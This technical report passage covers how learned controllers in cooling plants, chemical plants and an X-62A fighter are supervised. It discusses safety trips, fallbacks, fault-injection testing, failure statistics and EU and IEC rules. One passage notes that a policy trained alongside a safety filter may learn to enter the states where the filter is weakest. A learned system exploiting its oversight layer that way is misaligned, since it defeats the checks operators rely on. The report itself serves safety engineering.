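When control is poor but the residuals stay near zero, the learned controller is the likely cause, and switching to the fallback controller is the right response. A disturbed residual suggests a fault in the plant, and switching is then not the right response. For example, if a sensor reads low, a fallback that uses the same sensor will act on the same wrong reading as the policy.

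With only one level sensor, neither a novelty score nor the residuals can tell a slow drift from a growing leak. The residuals also respond within a few seconds, while the performance score took 24 seconds. Until the program has enough evidence, it may therefore have to hold the valve within a range that is safe in every case, such as the cap of 4 points.

Unfamiliar conditions can also invalidate the plant model, as with the valve that delivered less than the model predicted at large openings. The supervisor would then report a plant fault when only the operating point is unfamiliar. The program should therefore also report when the plant model is outside its tested range. If the policy and the model are both outside their ranges, the supervisor can no longer identify the cause from a disturbed residual.

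None of the four robot studies tests the combination. Their monitors use images, robot positions, planned actions and the policy's internal signals, but don't check the robot's motors and sensors against a model of the hardware. To test the combination, researchers could introduce sensor faults, actuator faults and harmless new conditions on the same machine, and count how often the supervisor chooses the right response.

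## Supervision of learned controllers in plants and aircraft

A few companies and the US Air Force have let learned controllers run real equipment and described how they supervised them. Most of their arrangements are simpler than combining policy monitors with plant residuals. In these, the learned controller works within fixed limits, and a conventional system or a person takes over when it reaches a limit or behaves oddly.

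### Google's data centres

Fans, pumps and chillers (machines that cool water) remove heat from a data centre's servers. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a program that recommended more efficient settings for this equipment, and operators decided which ones to apply. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found this too much work. Google then let the program apply the settings itself.

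Every five minutes, the program collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program discards settings with uncertain predictions and settings that would break a safety constraint, then picks the most efficient of the rest. A control system at the data centre checks the choice against its own constraints before applying it.

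If the program breaks a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also return to the conventional rules at any time. Google limited the program to a narrow range of settings, which gave up some possible savings. Gamble and Gao don't say whether the two constraint checks share temperature sensors. If they do, both are open to a common-cause failure.

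Cooling was 12 per cent more efficient than in the past when direct control began, and about 30 per cent more efficient nine months later. The comparison is with historical records, so other changes at the data centres may account for part of the improvement. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40 per cent from the earlier recommendations. If the two figures have comparable baselines, direct control's narrower operating range may explain why its savings were smaller. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't report how often it fell back to the neutral state or how often operators took over.

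Reviewers disagree about whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it was, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. The distinction matters little for supervision, because networks trained on data choose the settings either way.

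### Two commercial buildings

DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane later tried a similar program on two chiller plants, one serving a university campus and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the limits, tests and difficulties in far more detail than Google did for its data centres.

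The program chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, pump flows and the number of pumps running. At one site, each chiller's water temperature had to stay between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 and 11 °C). Engineers left the number of running chillers to fixed rules, because switching a chiller on or off commits the plant to that choice for two hours. Conventional control loops still made the fast adjustments needed to reach each setting.

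Keeping those loops limits the harm from a bad choice. Suppose a learned controller on the example tank can only request a level up to 10 cm above normal, while the conventional rule moves the valve. The real level then settles at most 8 cm too high. If the learned controller moved the valve itself, an opening of 10 points would take the level past the 20 cm limit in five seconds.

The engineers wrote 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the resulting measurements. The program can guarantee that its settings obey the first 59 by checking them before it sends anything. The other 24 depend on how the plant responds, so ten neural networks predict the highest or lowest value of each measurement over the next 15 minutes. The program rejects a setting if the average of the ten predictions plus one standard deviation passes the limit.

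That margin is thin. If the spread between the networks matched their real error, and the errors were Gaussian, a setting that only just passed would break the limit 16 per cent of the time. The program also picks the best of up to 100,000 combinations at each step, which favours over-optimistic predictions. Luo and colleagues could accept this because the building managers tolerated small breaches, but an overflow limit would need a much wider margin.

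The program retrained every day during the tests and used 5 per cent of its decisions, about 14 a day, to try promising settings whose effects were uncertain. These settings also had to pass the constraint checks. With daily retraining, no version of the controller runs long enough to build up its own failure record.

Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and the learned program took over only when an operator flipped a switch. The rule-based controller automatically took over again if the program broke a constraint by more than a set amount or found no permitted setting. Either company could also turn the program off, and Trane had to flip the switch again to restart it. The building's control system ran its own safety checks and could change a setting before passing it on.

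Each test lasted three months, with the program and the rules controlling the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The program used 9 per cent less energy than the rules on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building, and it met the measurement limits about as often.

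This comparison is much stronger than a comparison against historical records. Trane's rules had also been improved before the tests, so the savings over an ordinary plant might be larger. But both tests took place between the hot and cold seasons, and the program saved less when high temperatures and loads pushed the equipment near its capacity.

### Problems during the building tests

Early versions of the networks made predictions without using the settings they were supposed to choose. Trane's rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use in the old records from other measurements alone. Their average error was low, but their predictions did not show which setting was better. The same networks predicted breaches of the measurement limits, so the defect could also affect the safety check.

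The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predictions with relationships they already knew. For example, running two chillers instead of one uses more energy at a low load and less at a high one. Although they had ten times as much data from the rules, they also trained the networks only on data from the learned program, which had tried a wider variety of settings.

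The constraints also caused problems. Building managers had never had to write them mathematically, and some combinations permitted no setting. Others ruled out settings in use under Trane's rules.

Sensors drifted, jumped, froze or gave impossible values. Automatic checks found many of these faults, but the engineers noticed others only because the program performed badly or the plant had switched it off. Takeovers therefore happened, but Luo and colleagues don't say how many.

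A learned controller can adapt to a sensor fault that needs a technician. In a case described by Luo and colleagues, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. The program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main reading to 45 °F. They present this as an improvement, and it is one if the chiller's sensor is wrong. If the main sensor reads 2 °F low instead, the readings are the same but the water is at 47 °F, above the limit. Only a third measurement could show which sensor is at fault.

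### A distillation column in Japan

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, a distillation column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The column has to hold a steady liquid level while using as much waste heat as possible, and rain or a sudden change in temperature can upset it. Conventional automatic control could not do this, so operators set two valves by hand.

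The plant's owner, JSR, and the control-system maker Yokogawa trained a reinforcement-learning controller to move these valves. They introduced it in stages (Yokogawa, 2022). They trained it on a simulator, then checked it against past records and live data. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators at first typed its suggested valve positions into the control system themselves. The companies then let it move the valves directly. They kept the existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

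The controller ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The product met its standards, and the companies reported that "basically, no human intervention was required". A trial this short can show that the controller copes with ordinary disturbances, but it is unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in several years.

JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials that April, and the test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran for almost a year without problems while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and that steam use was 40 per cent lower than under manual control. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. The steam saving is relative to earlier manual operation, whereas the building tests alternated days between the methods they compared.

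In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same control model could stay in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown, and presented this as evidence of robustness. This is hard to reconcile with its later report that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Unless the announcement refers to a different shutdown, the year of operation does not show that the original model could cope with the modified plant.

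During the 35 days, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They are now comfortable with it, and it is in routine use and works within 5 per cent of the target level. Staff say that they can stop it and return to normal operation, and that the plant has its own safety instrumentation.

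Those calls point to a weakness in human supervision. An operator who sees an unfamiliar valve movement can't easily tell a clever action from a faulty one, and one who has grown used to such movements may wait longer before stepping in. Conventional automation had failed on these two valves, so the fallback to normal operation presumably means controlling them by hand, a difficult task that the operators now rarely practise.

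### A gas plant in Saudi Arabia

A larger installation, at Aramco's Fadhili plant, uses the same learning method. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* reports that several learned controllers now directly run the plant's acid gas removal, which uses a liquid containing amines to take unwanted gases out of natural gas. Yokogawa announced the installation on 29 October 2025. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes training on a simulator followed by a three-phase rollout, with the plant's existing safety functions still in use.

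According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*, the interlocks remained fully intact. Preliminary results showed that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. The last result doesn't show how many interventions remained or why operators made them. The companies were still evaluating the installation when they announced it.

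Limits are also harder to set when several learned controllers act on one process. On the tank, an inlet valve held 3 points too far open raises the level by 15 cm, which is within the limit, but two such valves would raise it by 30 cm. The limits therefore have to cover the controllers' combined effect, even if each controller stays within its own limits.

Other companies still leave the final decision to people. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that recommend settings at plants in Germany and Belgium, where operators review each recommendation. In one process, daily steam use fell by an average of 6 per cent after operators began using the models. Evonik is developing a way to send the results to the control system automatically, as Google did in its data centres.

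### Learned agents in a fighter aircraft

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force uses to imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, learned agents flew it 12 times against simulated opponents, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. In September 2023, an agent flew it in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

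The agents had far more authority than the learned controllers in the plants. They could roll and pitch the aircraft and pull it through hard turns. The Air Current describes the main protection, a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the agent, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot on board. The Air Force upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning but left the trips unchanged.

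Bill Gray, the test school's chief pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. But he said every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The trips did not depend on the agent, so the teams could change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. DARPA (2023), the US defence research agency that ran part of the programme, lists four developers whose agents flew on the aircraft.

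The agents needed those limits. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in a simulation that had no rules against overloading the airframe. The developers added such rules before the live flights. The simulated victories are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent fights within safe limits, and the results of the real dogfights are classified.

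A human can't guard against every hazard in such a test. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed on a collision course, they were just over a second from impact. A safety pilot would have had to act well before then, so the test plan had to include that margin.

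*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft in formation with another. A runtime-assurance system provides collision avoidance, and the aircraft's own safety trips form a second switching layer. Extra distance gives the safety pilot on either aircraft room to recover. A human pilot flies the aircraft into and out of the test area.

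Kohler writes that during the dogfights the pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI agent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for 21 earlier missions. Neither account gives the number of automatic safety trips, which take control from the agent without the pilot touching the switch. The fact that pilots didn't use the switch therefore doesn't show how often the agents approached a limit.

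The Air Force has since tested protections that intervene earlier. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a barrier filter completed all 14 of its test points on the X-62A in September 2024, even when the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. But a human was flying, so the test did not show how the filter and a learned agent affect each other. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 of rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its user.

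The Air Force wants to use these lessons in uncrewed combat aircraft, which have no safety pilot on board. Something else would have to take over after the trip system stabilises the aircraft, and the X-62A flights did not test a replacement for the pilot in that role.

### Comparing the installations

The results in the table come from the developers and operators themselves, some of them through the press.

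| Installation | What the learned controller could change | Limits around it | Who or what could take over | Time in control | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's data centres | Cooling settings | A narrow range and two constraint checks | Conventional rules, operators | Nine months by mid-2018 | About 30% better cooling efficiency |
| Two commercial buildings | Cooling settings | 83 constraints and the building system's own checks | Trane's rules | About six weeks at each site | 9% and 13% less energy |
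| Yokkaichi distillation column | Two valves | Existing interlocks and safety instrumentation | Operators using the normal control system | 35 days, then almost a year, then routine use | 40% less steam |
| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal | Existing interlocks | Not stated, though operators do intervene | In use since 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam |
| X-62A | The aircraft's movements | More than 200 safety trips | Safety pilot | Separate test flights since December 2022 | No takeover by pilots in the dogfights |

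Learned controllers in the plants commonly have narrow authority. The X-62A's agent has more freedom, so the trips have to compensate for it. The two buildings kept conventional loops between the learned program and the equipment. At Yokkaichi, the controller worked through the existing control system but chose the valve positions itself. The X-62A and the two chemical installations relied on protection that predated the learned controller. The two cooling accounts describe constraint checks and fallbacks, but no separate trip.

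These cases probably look more favourable than is typical, because companies have more reason to publish successful trials than abandoned ones. Some of the evidence also comes from short tests, such as a deployment described in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* whose experiments lasted only 1 to 1.5 hours each.

The largest gap in the evidence is how learned controllers and their supervision behave under hardware faults. Real sensor faults occurred during the building tests, but Luo and colleagues did not measure how reliably the supervision handled them. Yokogawa and JSR used past records to check what their controller would have done during problems, but did not publish the results. Such a check is also limited because the recorded data do not change in response to the new controller's commands. In the tank example, the check could show that the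 controller opens the valve when the sensor reads low, but the recorded level would not then rise.

The accounts also do not give the number of takeovers and automatic trips, the cause of each, or the hours of operation. Without those figures, an engineer who wants to put a similar controller on the tank cannot replace the assumed rate of 0.1 dangerous failures a year with a measured one.

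## Testing and approving a supervised learned controller

One way to find out how often a learned controller fails dangerously is to run it and count. For rare failures, this takes too long. If failures happen at random at a steady rate of λ an hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which drops to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, an assessor can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence only that

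failure rate ≤ 3 / n

Even if the 35-day (840-hour) trial in Yokkaichi contained no dangerous failure, it supports an upper bound on the dangerous failure rate of only 0.0036 an hour, or 31 a year. IEC 61511 lets engineers assume a rate as low as 0.00001 an hour for an ordinary control system. Demonstrating that rate would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. If one failure occurred, the trial would have to last 54 years.

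Bad controllers can also pass short trials. A controller that fails once a year on average has a 91 per cent chance of completing 35 days without a failure. One that fails once a month has about a one in three chance.

Ten identical tanks could collect the 34 years of operation in 3.4 years if they all run the same version of the controller in conditions typical of its later use. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the tank needs less than two weeks, but it can reveal only failures its model can produce.

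### Putting the safety claim on the simple layers

The evidence this formula requires is much easier to gather for a float switch, because engineers can pool the records of many switches of one design. If 300 such trips each spend a year in service without developing a hidden fault, their combined record supports an upper bound of 0.01 faults a year per trip, the rate assumed for the tank's trip. Engineers can also list the few ways a float switch can stick and test for each of them. A learned policy is often the only one of its kind, and its record starts again when someone retrains it.

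An assessor should therefore let as little as possible depend on the policy. Suppose the owner of the tank assumes that the learned controller suddenly drives the level up once a year, too fast for the operator to help. The owner adds a safety filter with its own computer and level sensor, which fails to stop the rise 1 time in 100. If p is again the probability that the trip fails when the tank needs it, the tolerable rate of 0.00005 overflows a year requires

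1 × 0.01 × p = 0.00005, so p = 0.005

The tank needed this same trip with its conventional controller. The owner can also check the assumed rate of once a year, because three years without such an event are enough to support it. After only 35 days without one, the rate could still be 31 a year, and the tank could overflow 31 times as often as the owner will accept.

### When the layers count as independent

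Multiplying 0.01 by 0.005 is correct only if the filter and the trip fail independently. If 2 per cent of the trip's failures have a cause that also disables the filter, the probability that both fail rises from 0.00005 to about 0.00015, which triples the overflow rate.

An assessor should accept the assumption only after checking that the two layers share no sensor, computer, power supply or valve, and that the learned controller cannot change either layer's settings. The check has to include maintenance, since the gauge and the switch at Buncefield were separate devices maintained by the same contractor. Technicians can test part of this by switching off one power supply or network connection at a time and noting which layers stop working.

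Training can also make the controller's bad actions tend to occur where the filter is weakest. If the policy was trained in a simulator that included the filter, it may have learned to enter the states in which the filter's model is least accurate, because the filter interferes least there. Testing the filter against commands from several other controllers, including deliberately bad ones, gives a fairer estimate of how often the filter fails.

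### The order of the evidence

Since operation alone cannot prove enough, the assessor needs several kinds of evidence. It makes sense to request them in this order, because a mistake is cheaper and less dangerous to find in the early steps:

1. Written requirements for each layer
2. Verification of the filter and the fallback controller
3. Simulation with injected faults
4. Tests on the real hardware
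5. Operation in advisory mode
6. Control of the plant, with authority that grows in steps

Each requirement should be specific enough that a test can show whether it is met. For the tank's trip, the requirements might be that the float switch acts at 15 cm, the shut-off valve closes within one second, the trip fails on no more than 1 demand in 200, and the trip needs no data from the control computer. For the learned controller, the main requirement sets the range of levels and valve positions in which the owner may use it.

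Verification means showing by calculation that the filter works in every permitted state and for every model error the engineers consider possible. If the tank's filter limit is 20 and the valve factor is 0.55 instead of 0.5, the level can settle at 20.95, so a filter that must tolerate this error needs a limit of about 19.1. The fallback rule u = −0.8 y easily passes the same check because a deviation still shrinks by more than half every second.

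### Injecting faults on the tank

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose to see how the layers respond. The plan has to combine faults in the plant, errors by the controller and failures of the supervision, because a layer that works well alone may depend on another that has failed. For the tank, the conditions could be:

- **Plant:** healthy; inlet valve jammed 5 points too far open; inlet valve half blocked; level sensor suddenly reading 5 cm low; level sensor drifting until it reads 25 cm low; leak of 0.5 cm a second.
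- **Learned controller:** working normally; holding the valve 4 points too far open; commanding an opening of 20 points; repeating its last command.
- **Supervision:** everything working; fault detector silent; filter passing every command; float switch stuck; and each pair of these three failures.

This gives 6 × 4 × 7 = 168 combinations. Running each one 100 times, with different starting levels and noise, takes 2,800 hours of simulated tank time if each run lasts ten minutes.

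Before the tests, the engineers should write down the results they expect. The table gives some predictions for a filter with a limit of 11.25 cm, a residual threshold of 1.5 cm and a level that starts at its desired value.

| Plant | Learned controller | Supervision | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Commands 20 points | All working | Filter holds the level at or below 11.25 cm |
| Healthy | Commands 20 points | Filter passes everything | Level passes 15 cm within 2 s and the trip closes the inlet |
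| Healthy | Commands 20 points | Filter passes everything, float switch stuck | Overflow within 3 s |
| Valve jams 5 points open | Normal | All working | Trip after 9 s, since the filter acts through the jammed valve |
| Sensor drifts to 25 cm low | Normal | All working | Alarm by the time the sensor reads 7.5 cm low |
| Sensor drifts to 25 cm low | Normal | Detector silent | Trip, while the display shows a level near normal |
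| Valve half blocked | Normal | All working | No alarm until the valve moves from its normal opening |

For each run, the program should record the highest real level, the detection delay, the diagnosis, the first layer to act and the time left when it acted. It should take the real level from the simulator, because the sensor may be the faulty part. It should also count false alarms in healthy runs and switches between controllers. A result that differs from the prediction needs an explanation even if the tank did not overflow. For instance, if the trip stops a rise that the filter should have stopped, the filter has failed its test.

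The share of runs that end in an overflow must be weighted by how often the faults occur in operation, because the plan causes them far more often. A combination that occurs 0.02 times a year and overflows the tank in 1 run out of 100 contributes 0.0002 overflows a year, four times the tolerable rate for the whole tank. To meet that rate, the combination's probability of an overflow must be at most 1 in 400, and showing this takes 1,200 runs without an overflow. A hundred such runs are enough only for combinations that occur less than about once in 600 years, so the common combinations need most of the computing time.

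### From hardware tests to direct control

Hardware tests reveal what the simulator left out, such as a shut-off valve that takes two seconds to close or a computer that sometimes sends its command late. Technicians first connect the real control computer to a simulated tank, then repeat the most important cases on the real tank. They can unplug the level sensor, freeze its signal, hold the valve still or cut the power to the computer. They should test the trip by raising the liquid or the float until the inlet closes, then confirm that the switch still works.

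In advisory mode, the learned controller receives live data and records the commands it would give, while the conventional rule moves the valve. The engineers count how often the filter would have intervened and examine the largest disagreements with the rule. This exposes faulty inputs and wild commands at no risk, but it hides errors whose effects build up. A learned controller that always opens the valve one point too far would look nearly harmless in the log, because the rule keeps the real level near its target. If the learned controller moved the valve, the same error would raise the level by 5 cm.

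The learned controller can then gain authority in steps. In the middle two stages of this table, it adds a limited correction to the rule u = −0.8 y. The levels assume an exact model.

| Stage | What the learned controller may do | Highest level it can cause | The same, with a sensor that reads 5 cm low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Nothing | 0 cm | 4 cm |
| Small corrections | Add up to 3 points | 3 cm | 7 cm |
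| Larger corrections | Add up to 8 points | 8 cm | 12 cm |
| Direct control | Anything the filter permits | 11.25 cm | 13.75 cm |

All these levels are below the float switch at 15 cm. If the trip acts at any stage, either something else has failed or an assumption was wrong, and the controller should go back to the previous stage until the engineers know which. They should set the conditions for moving to the next stage before the trial starts, so that nobody relaxes them because production had a good month.

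Hours collected at one stage count only partly towards the next, because a policy that can shift the level by only 3 cm never meets the situations it could create with full authority. The early stages are mainly useful for checking the sensors, the monitors and the assumed model errors. The count of dangerous events has to start again when the policy is given direct control.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

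The rules depend heavily on whether the learned component is a controller or a safety function. On the tank, a neural network that moves the inlet valve is a learned controller. A network that closes the shut-off valve based on camera images is a learned safety function, and there might be no simpler layer to back it up.

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to the process industries. The 2010 second edition of IEC 61508 has no specific requirements for machine learning. Its software part mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and recommends against it at SIL 2 and above. That recommendation applies to safety functions, so it doesn't prevent an engineer from using a neural network in a control loop backed by a conventional trip. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable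 electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of the third edition's first part, with publication listed for 7 September 2026.

In January 2024, ISO/IEC published more specific guidance in the technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It treats three uses separately: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The tank with a learned controller and a float switch belongs to the second group. The report describes methods and risk factors but sets no requirements.

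A planned technical specification, TS 22440, would add requirements for the same three uses, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 will contain examples, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of that part on 11 April 2026. An older document on machine learning in machinery, listed by AI Standards Hub (2021), covers only applications designed to act within specific limits and excludes safety systems that contain AI.

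### The EU's machinery and AI laws

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk. An outside body must assess any safety component that has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which this assessment is compulsory, including these components and machinery with such a system built in. A learned controller that performs no safety function falls into neither of these two categories.

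The controller's machine still has to meet the general requirements for control systems. A fault in the hardware or logic must not create a hazardous situation. If the machine's behaviour evolves, the control system must keep it within its defined task and space of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must also enable a log of safety software versions going back five years and, for self-evolving machines, a record of one year of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems.

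The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a network that stops learning before installation. The preamble exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only executes programmed functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its functions in the usual sense. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that training counts as evolution, so most machine-learning components would need the stricter treatment. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading, but it is also the more cautious assumption for a manufacturer.

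The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) exempts machinery from most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which would have imposed a second set of technical requirements on the same machines. It also requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then the general safety requirements hold, but EUROGIP notes that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet.

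For other products, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in products that already need third-party assessment. Safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity are listed separately, and the duties apply to them from 2 December 2027.

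The 2026 amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". The European Union excluded AI used only for non-safety aspects of purposes such as optimising performance, but kept any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A network that only lowers a building's cooling bill should therefore fall outside the definition. The tank's learned controller is harder to classify because its purpose is steady production, but a bad command could cause an overflow. The definition includes nothing about other protective layers, so an owner can't be sure that an independent trip keeps the controller outside it.

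### Machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing its own rules. It published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance on 6 March 2024, as Waller notes in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The framework requires developers to define the operating conditions in which a learned component has to work, so an assessor can compare those conditions with the training data.

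EASA's first regulatory proposal on AI followed in November 2025. It covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, including systems based on supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). A second proposal, due in 2026, is to apply this general framework to the separate areas of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). EASA (2026) also presented a proposed third issue of the guidance in a paper for a conference in September 2026. A learned controller that flies an aircraft without human involvement would go beyond both kinds of AI in the first proposal.

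### Approving changes after retraining

Retraining replaces the part that the assessor tested. How much of the evidence survives depends on what else changes with it.

| Change | Repeat | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| New policy with the same inputs and authority | Fault injection, advisory mode, calibration of the policy's monitors, staged deployment | Proofs for the filter and fallback, tests of the trip |
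| Wider range of levels or valve movements | All of the above, plus tests of the plant model, alarm thresholds and filter limits | Tests of the trip, if the hazards are the same |
| New sensor input | All tests of the policy, plus the check for shared equipment | Proofs for the filter, if it does not use the sensor |
| New filter or fallback | Verification, fault injection and hardware tests of that layer | Separate tests of the trip |
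| New control valve | Everything that depends on the valve's speed or factor | Tests of the float switch and shut-off valve |

The first row applies only if the filter's proof covers every possible command and the engineers measured the model error over the whole range of valve movements. The fault-injection runs are easy to repeat, and running both versions with the same starting levels and noise shows directly which cases have become worse.

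The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover software updates the manufacturer already foresees, so the original approval can include planned retraining. An unplanned change is a substantial modification if it creates or increases a risk and makes certain new protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets the law, but need not retest unaffected machines in the same assembly. High-risk systems already on the market when the amended AI Act's duties begin generally become subject to them only after a significant design change, so redesigning the network could bring an older installation under the new rules.

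A controller that keeps learning online is hard to approve because it changes after passing its tests. With daily retraining, as in the two commercial buildings, each version runs for 24 hours, which is only enough to support an upper bound of 0.125 failures an hour. An assessor could instead assess the training procedure and add up the operating hours of all the versions it produces. This assumes that the next day's data will resemble the earlier data, and a drifting sensor would break that assumption. The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems to prevent changes to settings or rules that could lead to hazardous situations, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase".

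One practical solution is to let a copy of the controller learn while the approved version runs the plant. Engineers test the copy at fixed intervals, release it only if it passes, and keep the previous version ready as a fallback. This is slower than letting the controller learn in operation, but every version that runs the plant has passed the same tests.

Another option is to let the controller learn continuously within a limit that is safe whatever it learns, such as the cap of 3 points on corrections to the tank's conventional rule. The assessor then has to approve the limit and the program that enforces it, and that part of the safety case is unaffected even if the network changes every second. The owner gives up any improvement that would need a larger correction.
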